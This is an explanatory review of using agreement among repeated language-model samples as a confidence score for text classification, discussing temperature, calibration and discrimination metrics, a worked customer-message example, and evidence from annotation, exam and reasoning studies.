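# Self-consistency as a confidence score for language-model outputs: repeated samples, confidence bins and accuracy

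## Repeated sampling, vote share and confidence bins

The self-consistency score is a measure of confidence in a large language model's output. The user asks the model the same question several times and takes the share of responses that give the most common answer as an indication of how far to trust that answer. This requires only the model's output, so it works without an answer key or the model's internal probabilities, which many commercial services withhold.

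Self-consistency scores are often used in classification, where a model gives each item a label from a fixed set, such as complaint or praise. Researchers and companies label thousands of texts this way, far more than they could check by hand, and a score that identified the likely mistakes would let them check only those. They often divide the scores into confidence bins, such as high, medium and low, then accept the labels in the high bin without review and send the rest to a human reviewer.

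### Why repeated answers differ

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. The network assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and the software draws one at random according to these probabilities. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, compare this draw to a weighted lottery. The software adds the drawn token to the text, and the network uses the extended text to compute the probabilities for the next draw. If a model labeling a customer's message gives "complaint" a probability of 0.8 and "other" 0.2, about one in five runs on the same prompt will return "other". If the model writes out some reasoning before its label, each token of the reasoning is also drawn at random, and an early draw can lead the model to a different conclusion.

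Temperature is the setting that controls how random the draw is. The network first gives each token a raw score z, and a function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities:

probability of token i = exp(zᵢ / T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here T is the temperature and the sum runs over all tokens. A smaller T widens the gaps between the raw scores. If two labels have raw scores of 2 and 1, the higher-scoring label has a probability of 73% at T = 1, 88% at T = 0.5 and more than 99% at T = 0.2. It is the more likely label at all three temperatures, but the other label is drawn less often as T falls. The same model, given the same text, can therefore return split or unanimous answers depending on the temperature.

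Temperature has less effect when the model already gives one answer a much higher probability than the others. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) asked a range of open models four-option general-knowledge questions, repeating each question ten times. The small Llama-3-8B model gave the same choice at least nine times out of ten on 53% of the questions at a temperature of 0.3, 25% at 0.7 and 11% at 1.0. For a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, the figures were 98%, 96% and 94%.

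At a temperature of 0, the software always picks the most likely token, so repeated runs should give identical outputs, but in practice some differ. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) reports two identical re-runs of a language-model judge at temperature 0, in which 96.7% and 93.3% of the outcome labels agreed. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) repeats the common explanation that parallel hardware causes the differences. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives a more careful explanation and identifies varying server load as the main reason that nearly all language-model services give varying results. A server processes many users' requests in one batch, and the batch size varies with the load. The batch size can change the order in which numbers are added, and because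 computers round when they add, the order affects the last digits of a sum. When two labels are almost equally probable, those digits can determine which one the model outputs. Users can neither see nor control the load. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* also notes that some services, such as GPT-5, offer no temperature setting at all.

### From samples to a score

Let k be the number of samples a user draws for each item. The label that comes back most often is the item's modal label, and users normally take it as the model's prediction. The vote share is

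vote share = number of samples that give the modal label ÷ k

If four of five samples are "complaint", the modal label is "complaint" and the vote share is 0.8. The self-consistency score is the vote share used as a measure of confidence. Other names for it include agreement and consistency score.

The number of samples, k, varies widely between studies. *An Empirical Study on Improving LLM-Based Issue Classification through Domain-Informed Analysis* (2026) uses three runs at a temperature of 0.2 and adopts any label that at least two runs share. If all three differ, it uses the label from the run with the highest predicted class probability. Some studies of reasoning problems draw 40 or 50 samples per question.

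With few samples, the vote share can take only a few values. Five samples and two labels allow only 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, because one label must have a majority. With four labels and many samples, the lowest possible share approaches 0.25. A vote share of 0.6 can therefore be the lowest possible result in one task and a fairly clear preference in another.

The vote share also doesn't reflect how the losing votes are distributed. Five samples that split 3–2 and five that split 3–1–1 both score 0.6. Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency*, tested two alternatives that distinguish these cases. One is the gap between the top two shares, which is 0.2 for the 3–2 split and 0.4 for the 3–1–1 split. The other is based on entropy, a measure of how spread out the answers are. When there are only two labels, all three measures rank items in the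 same order, so the choice between them affects only calibration.

Using agreement between samples as a confidence score grew out of a method for raising accuracy. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had models reason step by step, drew 40 solutions to each problem and kept the most common final answer. They expected correct solutions to agree with each other more often than wrong ones. The method raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics problems. They also found that the share of agreeing solutions correlated with accuracy, and suggested using it to estimate uncertainty. Later papers developed this suggestion into a method. Pangakis, Wolken and Fasching (2023), in *Automated Annotation with Generative AI Requires Validation*, applied it to social-science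 texts, with at least seven labels per text. *Program-Aided Reasoners (better) Know What They Know* (2023) used it for models whose token probabilities were unavailable, and *Methods to Estimate Large Language Model Confidence* (2023) had GPT-4 diagnose each medical case eleven times.

*Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025), in which GPT-4 and GPT-4o labelled each text five times, treats a label that appears in all five runs as a sign of high model confidence. Keeling and Street explain that if a model names the same film director in 95 of 100 trials, researchers credit it with a confidence of about 95%. They argue that nobody has yet established that models have degrees of belief, or that counting answers would measure them if they did. Researchers can still sort labels by vote share, which is a frequency, without settling that question, provided that labels with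 higher shares are more often correct.

### Measuring whether the score works

Testing this requires gold labels, which are reference answers usually set by people. Majority correctness is 1 if the modal label matches the gold label and 0 otherwise. Sample accuracy is the fraction of an item's samples that match the gold label. Suppose the gold label is "other", and three of five samples are "complaint" and two are "other". The vote share is then 0.6, majority correctness is 0 and sample accuracy is 0.4. Majority correctness is the relevant measure for anyone who acts on the modal label. Sample accuracy cannot serve as a confidence score because computing it requires the gold label, and a confidence score is meant for cases where the gold label is unknown.

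A confidence score can have good discrimination but poor calibration, or the reverse. Discrimination is how well the score ranks correct predictions above wrong ones, and calibration is how closely its values match the accuracy of the predictions that receive them.

A common measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every correct prediction scores higher than every wrong one.

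Spearman's rank correlation (ρ) is the ordinary correlation between the ranks of the scores and the ranks of the outcomes. It ranges from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relation. Majority correctness has only two values, which creates many ties, so even a perfect ordering usually gives a correlation below 1. The correlation also depends on which measure of correctness is used. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, drew 50 samples per question from GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, on GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions with four options. The self-consistency score had a rank correlation of 0.21 with majority correctness and 0.12 with sample accuracy, and the second value could not be distinguished from zero on those data.

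Calibration has a standard illustration in Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*: of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures the departure from this ideal. It groups the items into bins, takes the gap between accuracy and average score in each, and averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

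ECE = Σ over bins of (items in bin ÷ all items) × |accuracy in bin − average score in bin|

The value is 0 for a perfectly calibrated score. Because it also changes with the width of the bins, Lyu and colleagues prefer the Brier score, which needs no bins. The Brier score is the average squared difference between an item's score and its majority correctness. Guo and colleagues warn that the usual plot of accuracy against confidence does not show how many items each bin holds (the bin's support).

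### Ten texts, five samples each

In an invented example, a shop wants to know which of ten customer messages are complaints. It sends each message to a model five times, allowing only the labels "complaint" and "other". It puts vote shares of 5 out of 5 in the high bin, 4 out of 5 in the medium bin and 3 out of 5 in the low bin. A staff member has supplied the gold labels.

| Text | Gold label | Samples (complaint–other) | Modal label | Vote share | Bin | Majority correctness | Sample accuracy |
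|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | complaint | 5–0 | complaint | 1.0 | high | 1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | complaint | 5–0 | complaint | 1.0 | high | 1 | 1.0 |
| 3 | other | 0–5 | other | 1.0 | high | 1 | 1.0 |
| 4 | other | 0–5 | other | 1.0 | high | 1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | complaint | 0–5 | other | 1.0 | high | 0 | 0.0 |
| 6 | complaint | 4–1 | complaint | 0.8 | medium | 1 | 0.8 |
| 7 | other | 1–4 | other | 0.8 | medium | 1 | 0.8 |
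| 8 | other | 4–1 | complaint | 0.8 | medium | 0 | 0.2 |
| 9 | other | 2–3 | other | 0.6 | low | 1 | 0.6 |
| 10 | other | 3–2 | complaint | 0.6 | low | 0 | 0.4 |

Text 5 might be a sarcastic message ("Wonderful, my third broken kettle this year") that the model classifies as praise every time. This would be a self-consistent error, a wrong answer that the model repeats across most or all samples.

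Seven of the ten modal labels are correct, an accuracy of 70%. The average accuracy of a single sample is 68%, so voting improves accuracy by only two percentage points.

| Bin | Support | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (5 of 5) | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| Medium (4 of 5) | 3 | 2 | 67% |
| Low (3 of 5) | 2 | 1 | 50% |

Support is the number of texts in a bin, not the number of samples. The high bin contains 25 answers from the model but has a support of five, because the answers cover only five texts, and sampling those texts more often would not increase it. Accuracy falls from bin to bin as one would hope, but the low bin has only two texts, so changing one gold label would move its accuracy by 50 points. One different sample for text 1 would also have put that text in the medium bin.

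AUROC compares each of the seven correct texts with each of the three wrong ones, which makes 21 pairs. The correct text has the higher score in 10 pairs and ties in 7, and each tie counts as half, so AUROC is (10 + 3.5) ÷ 21, or 0.64. The rank correlation between vote share and majority correctness is 0.25. Both results indicate that correct texts tend to have higher vote shares, but the association is modest, largely because text 5 shares the top score with the four best predictions.

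The average score exceeds accuracy by 0.20 in the high bin, 0.13 in the medium bin and 0.10 in the low bin. Weighting these gaps by support gives an ECE of 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.13 + 0.2 × 0.10, or 0.16. The shop could correct the scores by relabelling the bins with their observed accuracies of 0.80, 0.67 and 0.50. ECE on these ten texts would then drop to zero, but AUROC would remain at 0.64 because the order of the texts would not change. Good calibration therefore does not show whether a score can be used to find mistakes.

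If the shop accepts only the high-bin predictions without review, its coverage (the fraction of items accepted this way) is 50%. Staff then read the other five messages and catch two of the three errors, but the error on the sarcastic message goes uncorrected. The shop pays for 50 model calls instead of the 10 needed to label each message once.

### Three views of what the score is worth

Across 27 annotation tasks, Pangakis and colleagues found that GPT-4's more consistent labels were more often correct. They recommend using the consistency score to find difficult texts, but insist on checking every new task against human labels. They would regard text 5 as an exception to the general pattern, in which accuracy falls from the high-confidence bin to the low-confidence one.

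The opposing view is that agreement shows only that an answer is repeatable. A model may return the same answer fifty times because it is right, but Ding lists other possible causes, including a memorised shortcut, a shared misconception and a preference for options in a certain position. On this view, text 5 is the worrying case, and more samples would not expose the problem. Ding still concludes that agreement has a positive but weak relation with correctness, and that the score is usable in some conditions as a "coarse, cost-saving signal".

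A more practical position is to treat the score as a coarse sorting tool, which need not be a trustworthy probability but has to sort better than something cheaper. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) compares four repeated samples with single-call signals on ranking quality, calibration and cost. The shop would have to decide whether catching texts 8 and 10 was worth 40 extra calls and the time to read five messages, when asking the model once how sure it was might have caught them too.

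## The case that agreement predicts correctness

The argument for trusting the self-consistency score rests on most questions having one correct answer and many possible wrong ones. If a model has learned something relevant, that makes every sample more likely to give the same answer, while slips and guesses lead to different answers in different runs. Agreement among many samples is then hard to explain unless the answer is correct. Wang and colleagues relied on this in their voting method for mathematics problems, where a chain of reasoning can go wrong at any step and two faulty chains seldom end at the same number.

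### What the argument assumes about errors

A fixed label set limits the number of different wrong answers a model can give, so wrong samples are more likely to agree. If a model picks labels at random, five samples will all agree on about one text in 256 when there are four labels, and one in 16 when there are two. In a two-label task, all wrong samples for a text have the same label, so samples disagree only when the model is right in some runs and wrong in others.

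Reiss (2023), in *Testing the Reliability of ChatGPT for Text Annotation and Classification*, likened repeated runs to a group of human coders, whose judgements researchers pool to avoid depending on one biased person. Reiss had GPT-3.5 classify 234 German website texts as news or not news, ten times for each combination of instruction and temperature. Pooling the runs made the labels more stable. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.75 between single runs at temperatures of 0.25 and 1, and 0.91 between the majority labels from ten runs at each temperature. Reiss did not compare the labels with human ones, so this result concerns only stability.

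Reiss treated the runs as independent because the model keeps no memory of earlier ones. The scattered-errors argument needs more than that. In its strongest form, it assumes that the model has the same probability p of being right on every text and in every run, whatever happened in the other runs. If a task has two equally common labels and a vote ends m to n, then

odds that the modal label is correct = (p ÷ (1 − p))^(m − n)

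With p = 0.7 and seven samples, a 4–3 vote is correct 70% of the time, a 5–2 vote 93%, a 6–1 vote 99% and a unanimous vote 99.7%. If this assumption held, sampling a modest model enough times would give answers that are almost certainly correct.

Repeated runs use the same model, prompt and text, even if they share no memory. A text that misleads the model once will probably mislead it again, so ten runs are more like repeated readings by one coder than readings by ten different coders.

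A weaker assumption is enough to make the score useful. Each text can have its own probability of receiving the right label. Repeated samples will nearly always be unanimous and right if that probability is 0.98, and unanimous and wrong if it is 0.02. The score can still separate good predictions from bad ones if the ratio of right to wrong labels is higher where the samples agree than where they disagree. Sampling does not guarantee this. It depends on the model, the task and the instructions, and researchers can only find out by comparing the model's labels with gold labels.

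### GPT-4 on 27 annotation tasks

Pangakis and colleagues made this comparison in the founding study for classification. Their 27 tasks came from 11 datasets used in recent articles in political science, psychology and general science journals. One task was to decide whether Cold War documents were about political or military matters, and another was to decide whether tweets criticised the findings of academic papers. They split every task with three or more labels into separate yes-or-no tasks, and used the human labels from the original articles as gold labels. All the datasets came from password-protected archives or directly from the researchers who made them, so GPT-4 is unlikely to have memorised the labels during training.

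The prompt was the codebook (the written instructions for human coders) or, where no codebook was available, a paraphrase of the article. GPT-4 labelled each text at least seven times at a temperature of 0.6. The labelling cost about $420 in total.

Pangakis and colleagues found that all of GPT-4's samples agreed on 85.1% of the texts. Accuracy on those texts was 19.4 percentage points higher than on texts where at least one sample differed. The difference was 16.4 points among texts whose gold label was "yes" and 21.4 points among those whose gold label was "no". Labelling texts repeatedly also gave better results than labelling them once at a temperature of 0, so at least some of GPT-4's errors varied between samples. Pangakis and colleagues suggest that researchers review any label with a score below 1.0.

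*Keeping Humans in the Loop* (Pangakis and Wolken, 2024), a later version of the work, reports the same three differences but describes the settings as at least five samples at a temperature of 0.7. The figures match to the decimal, so they probably come from one set of results, and the later paper adds little independent support.

The high rate of unanimity rules out the strongest form of the argument, which assumes that samples are independent. GPT-4's mean accuracy over the 27 tasks was 85.5%. For the majority of seven independent samples to be right that often, each would have to be right about 69% of the time, and all seven would agree on only about 7% of texts. GPT-4 was unanimous on twelve times as many. Its samples mostly gave the same answer, both on texts it got right and on texts it got wrong.

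The 19.4-point gap also makes it possible to estimate where the errors lie. Assume that accuracy over all the texts equals the mean task accuracy of 0.855, and let a be the accuracy on texts with a split vote. Then

0.851 × (a + 0.194) + 0.149 × a = 0.855

a = 0.855 − 0.851 × 0.194 = 0.690

Accuracy on unanimous texts is then 0.690 + 0.194, or 0.884. For every 1,000 texts, this gives:

| Vote | Texts | Accuracy | Errors | Share of all errors |
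|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 851 | 88% | 99 | 68% |
| Split | 149 | 69% | 46 | 32% |
| All texts | 1,000 | 85.5% | 145 | 100% |

A reviewer who reads the 149 texts with split votes will find 46 errors, about twice as many as the 22 or so expected in 149 texts chosen at random. About two thirds of all errors would still go unreviewed because they are in the unanimous labels, which are more accurate but nearly six times as numerous.

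The estimate depends on the overall accuracy assumed. A mean over tasks counts every task equally, while accuracy over all texts gives more weight to larger tasks. The two would be nearly equal with the 1,000 test texts per task that Pangakis and Wolken describe. Even if they differed somewhat, the unanimous texts would still contain most of the errors, with 73% at an overall accuracy of 0.80 and 61% at 0.90. All these figures describe GPT-4 in 2023 and will differ for a model that is more accurate or more consistent.

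### Combining easy and hard tasks

A gap measured over many tasks can arise even if the score is useless within each of them. Suppose that a model labels 1,000 texts in an easy task and 1,000 in a hard one. In this invented example, accuracy within each task is the same for unanimous and split votes:

| Task | Unanimous texts | Correct | Split texts | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 950 | 912 (96%) | 50 | 48 (96%) |
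| Hard | 600 | 420 (70%) | 400 | 280 (70%) |
| Both | 1,550 | 1,332 (86%) | 450 | 328 (73%) |

Unanimous votes have a 13-point advantage in the combined figures because most of the split votes come from the hard task. The score would not help someone working only on the hard task.

This may explain some of the gap that Pangakis and colleagues found, since GPT-4's accuracy ranged from 67% on its worst task to 98% on its best. The problem wouldn't arise if they averaged the gaps within tasks, but they report the difference "across tasks", which could also mean that they pooled the texts.

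Even if the analysis pooled texts from all the tasks, differences between tasks can hardly explain the whole gap. If the tasks were about equal in size, there would be as many texts with split votes as there are texts in four of the 27 tasks. If the score carried no information within tasks, accuracy on the split-vote texts could fall to 69% only if GPT-4 split its vote on nearly every text in its four worst tasks and almost never elsewhere, and if its accuracy on all four was close to the minimum. That pattern is possible but very unlikely, so the score probably carried some information within tasks too. This doesn't show how much information it carried in any one task, which a researcher with a single task needs to know.

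Rare labels could also make agreement look more predictive of correctness than it is. The share of texts with a "yes" label ranged from 0.04% to 70.7% across the tasks, according to Pangakis and Wolken. Where "yes" is very rare, a model that always answers "no" is unanimous and nearly always right, even if it cannot tell the two kinds of text apart. But GPT-4's unanimous votes were also more accurate than its non-unanimous ones on texts whose gold label is "yes", where a habit of answering "no" would have made them less accurate.

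### Examination questions

An exam provides an answer key and a single kind of task. In *Assessing the Accuracy and Reliability of Large Language Models in Psychiatry*, Hanss, Sarma and colleagues (2025) took 150 five-option questions from a preparation book for US psychiatry certification. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each question ten times, at a temperature of 0.6.

Their measure of consistency was the variance of the five options' shares. It is 0 if a model picks every option twice and 0.2 if it picks the same option all ten times. The correlation between this measure and the correctness of the model's first answer was 0.304 for GPT-3.5, 0.682 for GPT-4 and 0.590 for GPT-4o. (The paper's abstract prints the GPT-3.5 figure as 0.340.)

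Hanss and colleagues also asked each model to rate, from 1 to 100, how likely it was to answer the question well. The ratings correlated with correctness at 0.211, −0.004 and −0.082, and only the GPT-3.5 value was distinguishable from zero. GPT-4o rated itself above 70 on every question, while GPT-4 rated itself below 20 on most of the questions it got right and most of those it got wrong.

Hanss and colleagues report how often each model repeated one answer in all ten trials, separately for questions it got right and wrong. Converting those percentages into approximate numbers of questions gives the accuracy of unanimous answers:

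| Model | Same answer all ten times | Correct | Answer changed at least once | First answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 9 | 9 (100%) | 141 | 78 (55%) |
| GPT-4 | 119 | 113 (95%) | 31 | 13 (42%) |
| GPT-4o | 112 | 107 (96%) | 38 | 24 (63%) |

This result is much better than the one from the annotation tasks. Only about a quarter of GPT-4's and GPT-4o's errors were unanimous, compared with an estimated two thirds of GPT-4's errors in annotation. GPT-3.5's perfect record is weak evidence because it covers only nine questions.

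The design of the study probably accounts for part of the difference. From the second trial on, Hanss and colleagues included the model's earlier answers to the same question in the prompt, to bring out inconsistency within a small number of trials. The ten answers were therefore not independent samples of one prompt, and the measure partly captures whether a model repeats an answer when its earlier ones are in the prompt. Unanimous answers may not be as accurate when a prompt is simply repeated ten times. The questions had also been online since 2020, so some of them may have been in the models' training data.

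The comparison put stated confidence at some disadvantage, because the models had to rate their confidence before answering. But *Position* (2026) cites separate evidence that models often overstate their confidence and that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs during training, can make this worse.

### Reasoning problems and short factual answers

Lyu and colleagues made a broader comparison on nine datasets of reasoning problems, including school mathematics and questions about family relations. They drew 40 samples per problem at a temperature of 0.4. For GPT-4, the vote share had an average Brier score of 0.119, where lower is better, compared with 0.154 for confidence expressed in its output as words such as "likely" and 0.181 for confidence expressed as a percentage. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the vote share scored 0.154, and a measure based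 on the model's output probabilities scored 0.252.

Overconfidence alone worsens a Brier score, but Lyu and colleagues also tested how well each confidence measure separates right answers from wrong ones. They chose the best cut-off for each measure on one set of problems and applied it to another. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, measures based on agreement scored more than twice as high as stated confidence on macro-F1, which weights recognising right answers and recognising wrong ones equally. The advantage was smaller on the family-relations problems, and for GPT-3.5 it nearly disappeared.

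Lyu and colleagues also found a possible weakness. The instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B had a worse Brier score than the base model, 0.216 against 0.183. They tested only one such pair, but people who label texts with a language model nearly always use an instruction-tuned one.

If the vote share measures a real preference in the model, more samples should measure it more precisely. Lyu and colleagues saw a sharp improvement with the first three to five samples and little further improvement after 15 to 20. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026), the Brier score of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B improved in every test as samples increased from 5 to 10 to 20. The paper attributes the general improvement to lower variance in the estimate. Extra samples reduce noise in the score, but they cannot make the model's preference more correct.

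Wrong answers can vary most when questions are open-ended. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions with short answers and no multiple-choice options. A typical question is who received a certain award in 2010. They put each question to several OpenAI models 100 times at a temperature of 1 and grouped answers with identical wording. They then sorted the questions by the frequency of the most common answer and divided them into 30 equal bins of about 144 questions, a reasonable sample for each bin.

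Accuracy rose with answer frequency for every model. For o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason before answering, accuracy roughly equaled frequency. The other models were less well calibrated, though larger models were better calibrated than smaller ones.

Wei and colleagues' method of choosing questions makes this result more impressive. The question writers looked at four responses from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and kept a question only if at least one response was wrong. This removed questions that all four responses got right and kept those that all four got wrong, which should have made frequent answers less accurate, but they were still the most accurate.

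SimpleQA is nevertheless weaker evidence about classification than its size suggests. About a third of its answers are dates and a quarter are names of people. A model guessing at a date will seldom give the same wrong one 60 times in 100, but a model guessing between two labels will give the wrong one about half the time, and a slight bias towards that label is enough to produce a clear majority for it. The result is good evidence that agreement is informative when errors scatter. It is less certain whether errors scatter when there are only two or three labels, and the annotation tasks are better evidence on that question.

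### When people disagree about the correct label

A factual question usually has an answer that can settle the matter. Many annotation tasks have only a coder's judgement, and careful coders sometimes disagree. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, studied such disagreements with 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. The three of them, all doctoral students with training in the field, labelled every text independently. They also ran seven open models on the same texts ten times at a temperature of 1.0 and recorded how often a model changed its label at least once, which is to say how often its vote share was below 1:

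| Model | Label changed, coders agreed | Label changed, coders disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 11.2% | 40.6% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 13.1% | 30.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.0% | 6.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 11.9% | 15.0% |
| Gemma 3-12B | 2.1% | 3.3% |
| Gemma 3-27B | 0.9% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0% | 1.9% |

For GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, a changed label was a useful sign that people would disagree about the text. Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B also changed labels more often on disputed texts than on clear ones, but the difference was not statistically significant for the other four models. Gemma 3-27B kept the same label through all ten runs on 98% of the texts that divided the coders, so its unanimity was almost no guide to whether a text was clear. Mistral 7B changed its labels fairly often, but nearly as often on clear texts as on disputed ones. A low vote share can therefore reflect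 a difficult text in one model and randomness in another.

These results affect how to interpret studies of accuracy, although they do not measure accuracy themselves. If two thirds of careful coders would label a certain kind of text "yes" and the gold label comes from one coder, a model that always gives the more common reading will still be marked wrong on a third of these texts. If its votes also tend to split on these texts, accuracy in the low-confidence bin will be low even though most coders would agree with the model's answers. This could explain part of the 19.4-point gap.

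Both research teams used the Cold War documents, which give some idea of how large the effect might be. When Nakamura and colleagues labelled a sample as political or military, pairs of coders agreed on only 64% of the texts. Some of the GPT-4 labels that Pangakis and colleagues counted as errors may therefore have been defensible readings. The 64% figure probably exaggerates the problem, because the three coders had no practice round and worked from a codebook based on the published article, whereas an expert produced the original gold labels. Pangakis and Wolken accept that human errors may have lowered GPT-4's measured accuracy. They found that GPT-4 did badly on tasks where the original coders had often disagreed, but that above this low range of agreement, higher agreement did little to predict better results.

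Conversely, a model can keep giving the same answer when a text has several acceptable ones. *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity* (2023) tested models on number sequences with more than one correct answer. The models gave matching answers across different contexts more often than chance would explain, yet still assigned a fair amount of probability to the other correct answers. A steady answer is therefore weak evidence that an item has only one right answer.

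In annotation, then, the evidence supports only the narrower claim that a label with a high vote share is more likely to match the one a human coder chose. That is enough for a researcher who wants to reproduce an existing coding scheme. Someone who wants to know what the texts contain also has to find out why the votes split. Pangakis and Wolken point out that inconsistency alone is not enough to distinguish poor performance from an ambiguous text or the randomness that temperature adds, but a researcher can distinguish them by reading the texts on which the votes split. Nakamura and colleagues recommend using disagreement, preferably between different models, to find where a codebook is unclear. When they rewrote the instructions for the Cold War documents with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, Krippendorff's alpha among the three coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and most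 of the newer models also came closer to the human labels.

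## The case that agreement shows repeatability, not truth

Critics of the self-consistency score argue that a high vote share shows only that the model would give the same label again. That label may be wrong every time, as with the sarcastic complaint in the shop example.

### More samples can strengthen a wrong majority

Suppose that a model labelling a text as "complaint" or "other" gives the correct label with a probability of 0.4. A single sample is then wrong 60% of the time, and a majority vote is wrong more often as the number of samples grows. If the correct label has a probability of 0.6, extra samples have the opposite effect:

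| Samples | Majority wrong, correct label at 0.4 | Majority wrong, correct label at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

In both cases, the vote share settles near 0.6. The two texts have the same distribution of vote shares at any number of samples, because they differ only in which label is correct. A user therefore cannot determine which kind of text they have by drawing more samples.

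Agreement can carry no information about whether a label is correct. Suppose that the correct label has a probability of 0.9 on 800 texts and 0.1 on another 200. With five samples per text, all five agree on 59% of the texts in each group. The most common label is correct on about 80% of the texts, whether or not all five samples agree.

An evaluation without gold labels cannot detect this problem. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models choose the better of two responses, 50 times for each of 29 tasks. On average, 11 runs were enough for the majority to match the 50-run majority 95% of the time. But the 50-run majority is the model's own verdict, and people might disagree with it.

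### Fifty samples per question

Ding measured how often repeated answers are wrong, using data from 53 participants in a graduate computer science course. Each participant compared GPT-4.1 nano with GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 mini with the full GPT-4.1, or GPT-4.1 mini with and without an instruction to reason step by step. They drew 50 samples per question at a temperature of 1. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, which gives four options per question, and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers.

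The study covers 394 questions and 265,000 samples. Several runners often sampled the same question, and each runner's 50 samples for one question in one condition form one entry, which makes 5,300 entries. The correlations below are rank correlations between the self-consistency score and majority correctness:

| Condition | GPQA: mean vote share | GPQA: accuracy | GPQA: correlation | AIME: mean vote share | AIME: accuracy | AIME: correlation |
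|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 0.76 | 40% | 0.21 | 0.39 | 23% | 0.47 |
| Mini, compared with nano | 0.83 | 51% | 0.30 | 0.51 | 32% | 0.59 |
| Mini, direct answer | 0.80 | 52% | 0.26 | 0.58 | 36% | 0.55 |
| Mini, step by step | 0.79 | 58% | 0.38 | 0.61 | 44% | 0.58 |
| Mini, compared with GPT-4.1 | 0.82 | 52% | 0.35 | 0.46 | 24% | 0.52 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.89 | 48% | 0.20 | 0.46 | 17% | 0.31 |

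All twelve correlations are positive and remain distinguishable from zero after correcting for twelve tests. Agreement is therefore informative even on these hard questions, but not very. If no two entries had the same vote share, ranking every correct answer above every wrong one would give a correlation of √(3a(1 − a)), where a is the accuracy. For GPT-4.1 on GPQA, that is about 0.87, while the actual correlation is 0.20.

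The correlations are higher on AIME, where wrong answers can scatter over a thousand numbers, than on GPQA, which allows only three wrong answers.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) reanalysed these data in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* and reported an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.85 for agreement. To study why samples agree when the majority is wrong, they used each question's other runs to estimate how often the model chose each wrong answer, then simulated independent samples that chose wrong answers at those rates.

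The simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement in runs with a wrong majority on GPQA, and 59% to 78% on AIME. Most of the agreement on wrong GPQA answers can therefore come from a stable preference for a particular wrong option, as the critics suppose. The simulation does not show whether that preference comes from a misconception about the subject or, for example, from a bias towards options in a certain position. Ding also found signs of such a bias.

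### Saturation

On GPQA, GPT-4.1 repeated itself more than the smaller models but was slightly less accurate than GPT-4.1 mini. Its vote share reached 0.8 in 77% of entries, and the modal answer was wrong in 48% of those. Ding reports the same two figures for the other conditions. Together with overall accuracy, they give an approximate error rate for the entries below 0.8:

| Condition on GPQA | Entries at 0.8 or above | Wrong at 0.8 or above | Wrong below 0.8 |
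|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| Mini, compared with nano | 67% | 43% | 61% |
| Mini, direct answer | 59% | 39% | 61% |
| Mini, step by step | 59% | 28% | 62% |
| Mini, compared with GPT-4.1 | 62% | 36% | 68% |
| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 48% | 65% |

The high-agreement entries are more accurate in every row. For GPT-4.1, however, almost half of them are still wrong. Of every 100 entries, 77 have high agreement, and these include about 37 of the 52 errors.

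GPT-4.1's scores are saturated, meaning most items have a vote share at or near 1. The score can barely separate these items, and no cut-off can put two texts that both score 1.0 in different bins. Saturation is common in classification too. In every configuration tested in *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions*, at least 84% of texts had a label that appeared in four or more of the five runs. GPT-4's labels were also unanimous on 85% of the texts in the 27 annotation tasks.

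Ding attributes GPT-4.1's low correlation to saturation. That may be true on GPQA, but saturation cannot explain the AIME result. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini both had a mean vote share of 0.46 on AIME, but the correlation was 0.31 for GPT-4.1 and 0.52 for GPT-4.1 mini. The AIME results are also hard to interpret because the people who ran the tests wrote their own prompts and unreadable answers counted as wrong.

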